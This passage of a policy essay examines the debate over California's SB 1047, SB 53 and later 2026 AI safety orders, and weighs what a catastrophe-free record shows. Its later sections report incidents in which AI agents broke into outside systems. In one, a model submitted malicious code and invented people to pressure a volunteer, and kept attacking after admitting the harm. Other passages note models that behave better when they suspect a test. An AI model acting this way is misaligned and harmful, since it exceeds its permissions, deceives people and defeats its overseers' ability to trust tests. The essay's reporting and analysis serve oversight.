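Wiener had the stronger argument on present harms. He listed nine other AI bills then before the Legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election deception and discrimination by automated systems. He explained that California usually passes such measures one at a time, so a bill on catastrophic harm did not mean that legislators were ignoring other harms. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, which confirmed Wiener's point.

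Wiener also replied to the complaint that standards were missing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had just published draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. He argued that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything.

After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress, told the Assembly speaker that there was still a "lack of evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, a sensible measure that a state could pursue alongside a bill like SB 1047. Although they opposed the bill, they praised its new requirement that developers publish their safety protocols, because it would shed light on the "true risks" of frontier systems. That requirement would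 have produced some of the evidence they said was lacking.

### The veto message

Newsom had hinted at his doubts in May, when he told an AI symposium that California should not "over indulge and chase a shiny object." His veto message of September 29 was more sympathetic to the bill's purpose. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve," and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

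Newsom objected that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science," and that SB 1047 was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define that phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how quickly AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading, which researchers can carry out before anyone has been hurt. His objection therefore differs from the argument that AI's record without catastrophe counts against regulation. He explicitly refused to treat the absence of a catastrophe as a reason to wait, and he would have had the same complaint about the bill's evidence even after a catastrophe.

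Newsom's message is less clear about what counts as evidence of a risk. He praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety," words that also appear in Lofgren's letter. He also praised his own recent bills on "specific, known risks." This emphasis is consistent with his statement about not waiting for a catastrophe if laboratory tests can demonstrate a risk, but not if only actual damage can. He also did not say how much evidence would be enough, and without a threshold, demanding evidence can delay a law for as long as waiting for a disaster would.

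Newsom separately objected to the bill's size thresholds. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on where and how people use a system. His objection to the thresholds has some merit, since a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have escaped the bill. But it is an argument for covering more models, and it has nothing to do with whether AI has caused harm. It also relies on the kind of prediction that the bill's opponents called hypothetical.

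In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was time to make changes. Leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, he said, so any suggestion that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence was "patently absurd." Their involvement shows that the bill had expert support, but it doesn't provide the analysis Newsom was asking for. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data," according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*.

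Zvi Mowshowitz went through Newsom's veto message line by line on his blog, thezvi. He did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow, and pointed out that the governor had recently worried about its chilling effect on small developers. He suspected that the real reason was lobbying, concern for the industry or presidential ambition. Those motives are guesses, but the inconsistency between Newsom's two objections is real. Newsom also wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, and Mowshowitz observed that SB 1047's main provision required developers to write, publish and follow one.

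Mowshowitz's more substantial criticism was that rules based on use would burden ordinary businesses with long lists of requirements while doing almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, and once its weights are public, the developer cannot stop anyone from using it for a forbidden one. This criticism is persuasive for open-weight models but less so for closed ones, since a company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

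### The California report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop rules. Its leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, built around the principle of "trust but verify."

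The group counted as evidence not only observed harms but also forecasts, simulations, comparisons with other industries and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. It argued that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. On this view, a legislature can base a law on evidence without waiting for victims. In a passage quoted in a California State Senate press release, the group said that evidence of models helping novices with weapons, and of concerns about losing control of AI, had grown since its draft of March 2025.

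Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. A California State Assembly analysis noted that critics still argued the evidence was too thin to justify regulation. The new law was considerably weaker than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
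| Financial threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
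| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The state also collects less information about near misses under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, although companies must report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

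Newsom had objected in 2024 to regulating models by size, yet he later signed a law with the same computing threshold and a revenue test that exempts small companies from most of it. This makes it hard to believe the threshold was a decisive reason for the veto. The report may have satisfied his demand for evidence, but the new bill also required much less of companies, and it is difficult to tell which led him to sign.

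### California in late 2026

By September 2026, in the opening clauses of his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom was citing several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so he was acting on warning signs, as he had said in 2024 that a government should. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

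One of those parts was the shutdown mechanism that Lofgren and Ramaswamy had both attacked. Five days after the order, Newsom named experts to carry it out. Their work was to include advancing a "kill switch," according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Outside review was also returning, through a law he had signed earlier in September that set up a system to certify independent organizations that examine AI models for safety risks.

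The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November. At the start of December, with about a month left in office, Newsom was planning a further order. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reported that it would let agencies prepare to enforce new AI safety laws before the Legislature passed them.

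## How safety advocates answer, and what a record without catastrophe can show

Supporters of SB 1047 answered the track-record argument by saying that if a legislature waits for a catastrophe, it will write its law after people have died, and that some mistakes with AI are irreversible. Opponents replied that people could say this about any new technology. The two sides disagree partly about how likely a disaster is, since four years without one are some evidence about the risk, and partly about what happened in those years.

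### Acting before there is proof

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill on August 7, 2024, the same day Lofgren wrote to Wiener about missing evidence. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They still thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary, and saw a real possibility that some would appear within years. They argued that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors said, companies should not mind being accountable for them.

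That last point overlooks some costs. A company that will never cause a disaster loses little by accepting liability for one, but it still has to pay for audits and paperwork. The letter also relies more on its signatories' expertise than on data. It does predict that the mistake of gutting the bill would become more evident within a year, when more capable models came out. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections nine months later gives that prediction some support.

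A week after the letter, Bengio (2024) made a stronger argument in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He pointed to an open-weight model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model once it was public. With much more capable models coming, he wrote, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting." When a company can recall a product, regulators can wait for the first accidents and learn from them, but testing an open-weight model may be useful only before release. The argument is weaker for closed models, which a developer can withdraw, although doing so does not repair damage already done.

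In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, called the general problem an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence and capabilities jump, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late to reduce the risk. The report did not claim that one error is always worse than the other.

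In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proposed a partial solution. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require labels, because labels produce information. Their 15 suggestions include registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

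They add that evidence is scarce partly because companies aren't required to produce this information and have reasons not to do so voluntarily. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers routinely warn engineers that an email about a possible defect may end up in front of a jury.

SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols, audits and incident reports were mostly procedural, but its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. The argument from missing evidence therefore supports most of the bill but gives little support to the ban.

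Casper and colleagues are less convincing about history. They print statements from the tobacco and climate disputes beside a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements do sound alike, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so people who asked for more proof were resisting existing evidence. Lofgren correctly pointed out that there was no evidence of mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also group Newsom with her, although he had refused to wait for a catastrophe.

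### The cost of acting early

Opponents can fairly reply that if a disaster would prove the danger but a year without one counts for nothing, no amount of good experience could ever justify loosening a restriction. The same standard would justify restricting gene-edited crops, a new particle collider and almost anything else, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe from them. This objection underlies Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis.

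Premature rules also have drawbacks. A start-up may have to hire lawyers before it has customers, and patients may wait longer for a useful medical tool. The rules may also require the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues themselves cite research finding that many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. Making those tests compulsory would have improved safety very little. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which is believable for a form but less so for a yearly audit.

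They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to keep the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk. Waiting makes sense if researchers can measure that risk before a dangerous model is in wide use. But if the first clear measurement is the damage itself, governments that followed his rule would act only after the harm, which is the danger of waiting in the evidence dilemma.

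The technology writer Andrew Sharp revived the complaint about testability in *Some of All Fears* (September 2026). He dismissed the "vague and unfalsifiable fears" of AI leaders and listed some of their earlier warnings. One dates from 2019, when Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by present standards, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and no disaster followed. This failed forecast was about AI, unlike those on Hyden's list.

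It also shows that such fears can be tested and found wrong. In the newest warning Sharp quotes, which is fairly specific, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If agents are nowhere near that ability in September 2027, he will have been wrong. Sharp's better points are about physical obstacles. For example, banks keep backups offline, and launching a nuclear weapon takes several people. Such obstacles would remain as models improve, so they are better evidence about future danger than a few years without catastrophe.

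### Four clean years in numbers

A simple calculation shows how far a clean record should move someone. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, a person is 20 percent confident that AI is dangerous, in the sense that it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The other 80 percent of the person's belief is that AI carries no such risk. Four years then pass without a catastrophe. If AI is dangerous, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656. If AI is safe, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

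(0.2 × 0.656) / (0.2 × 0.656 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.14

The person's belief that AI is dangerous should fall from 20 to about 14 percent, so an advocate who gives a clean record no weight against a danger of this kind is mistaken. But the belief falls slowly. On these assumptions, it would take 15 years without a catastrophe to bring it below 5 percent.

The result changes if the danger begins only above a level of capability that models have not yet reached. Four years without a catastrophe are then certain whether or not AI is dangerous, so the belief stays at 20 percent. In an intermediate case, the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and doubles every year.

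| If AI is dangerous, the yearly chance of catastrophe is | Chance of four clean years | Belief that AI is dangerous, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, every year | 66% | 14% |
| 1 percent at first, doubling each year | 86% | 18% |
| zero until models reach a capability they do not yet have | 100% | 20% |

In the doubling case, after four years without a catastrophe, the person is slightly less convinced that AI is dangerous but has more reason to worry about the next year. The overall chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.2 percent in the first year (20 percent of 1 percent) to about 2.8 percent in the fifth, because the yearly risk, if AI is dangerous, has reached 16 percent.

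A separate calculation, which requires no starting belief, shows that four years without a catastrophe cannot by themselves rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a constant yearly risk of up to about 53 percent. At a 53 percent risk, the chance of four clean years in a row is about one in twenty (0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05), which is the cutoff for 95 percent confidence. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but people who think it was low must have some basis for that view other than the record. Ruling out even a 10 percent yearly risk in this way would take 29 clean years.

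The 14 percent and 53 percent figures both assume that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent. The risk changes as capability grows, because a model from 2026 can do things that no model from 2022 could. The years are not independent either, because the same companies, and often the same security weaknesses, carry over from one year to the next. Some of this favors the skeptics, since developers also learn from their mistakes. Safeguards could in principle improve faster than the danger grows, but the number of years without a catastrophe does not show whether they are doing so.

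Skeptics complain about exactly the case in which the belief stays at 20 percent, because a past without catastrophe can't weaken it. The belief can still be tested if its supporters name the capability in advance. If models reach that capability and are widely used for years without a disaster, the belief should fall in the ordinary way. An advocate who responds by naming a higher capability each time deserves less trust with each change.

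### When a clean record is strong evidence

Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, mostly in aircraft of familiar designs, so the next flight is much like the last. After a million flights without a given kind of accident, the same calculation excludes, at 95 percent confidence, a risk above about three in a million per flight. Investigators study small failures as well as crashes, so they would probably have seen signs if something were going wrong.

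Casper and colleagues give the opposite example, the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. There had also been warning signs that a count of disasters would have missed. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals that later failed, and managers overruled engineers who wanted to postpone the last launch.

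People have had an enormous number of ordinary conversations with chatbots without causing a catastrophe, so another one with a similar model is very unlikely to start one. Those conversations are weak evidence about the safety of an agent that works for days with access to computer networks, because that is a different activity and often involves a different model.

Warning signs are also useful only if somebody looks for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing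 else as bad. The wider search is reassuring about the transcripts it covered, but the company's record had looked cleaner than it was for half a year.

### The record in 2026

By December 2026 AI had caused no catastrophe. That record can still include present harms, which have already hurt people or organizations on a smaller scale, and near misses, which were stopped before they did serious damage.

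The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a near miss in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

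The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still misbehaved. The incident was also a near miss for an ordinary cyberattack, far short of mass casualties. But AISI judged that in several cases only human alertness kept the agent from succeeding, and that is a weak defense against a more capable model.

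Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a closed simulation to find out whether this mistake explained its conduct. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every trial, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also wrote in its notes that it must not attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

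Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested also attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognized that it might be in a test. A clean record in laboratory tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can tell when it is being tested.

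People were already using AI to cause harm in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Midha's 2024 claim that attackers' methods would stay the same, but more attacks of a familiar kind still do more damage.

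### LeCun's explanation

The incident that drew the most attention in 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar events (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed." He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

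He is right about much of this. All four of Anthropic's own incidents happened in tests by the same outside partner, which told the models they had no internet connection but gave them one through a faulty setup. His explanation fits the AISI case less well, because the internet access there was intentional and nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also the models, for reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had earlier told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back.

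Even where LeCun is right, his explanation is a weak argument against regulation. Inspectors exist largely to prevent avoidable accidents, and if the labs are bad at security, there is more reason for someone else to check their work.

It is harder to say how alarming the incidents are. Sharp considers the damage from the Hugging Face break-in exceptionally limited and the reporting on it overdramatic. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, expects much worse if AI keeps advancing at this pace without more attention to safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck. Both can be right, because an incident that did little damage reveals little about how a more capable agent would behave. The incidents do weaken the claim that dangerous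 conduct by AI is hypothetical, but they provide much less evidence about the chance of mass deaths.

### Why the risk was low in July

The best evidence on that chance comes from outside reviews of the companies' own assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) was low. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal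 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

That reason matters to anyone using the past as a guide. A driver may have no accidents because she drives well or because she has never left the parking lot, and only the first is reassuring when she turns onto a highway. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, a clean record would be some evidence that they would keep working. But if the risk was low because the models were weak, the record is little evidence about stronger models. This is the case in the table where four clean years change nothing.

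Anthropic also relies on a track record. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable as long as each model resembles the one before, but the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

On November 5 METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly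 as a year earlier. Faster development means that findings about the July models go out of date sooner.
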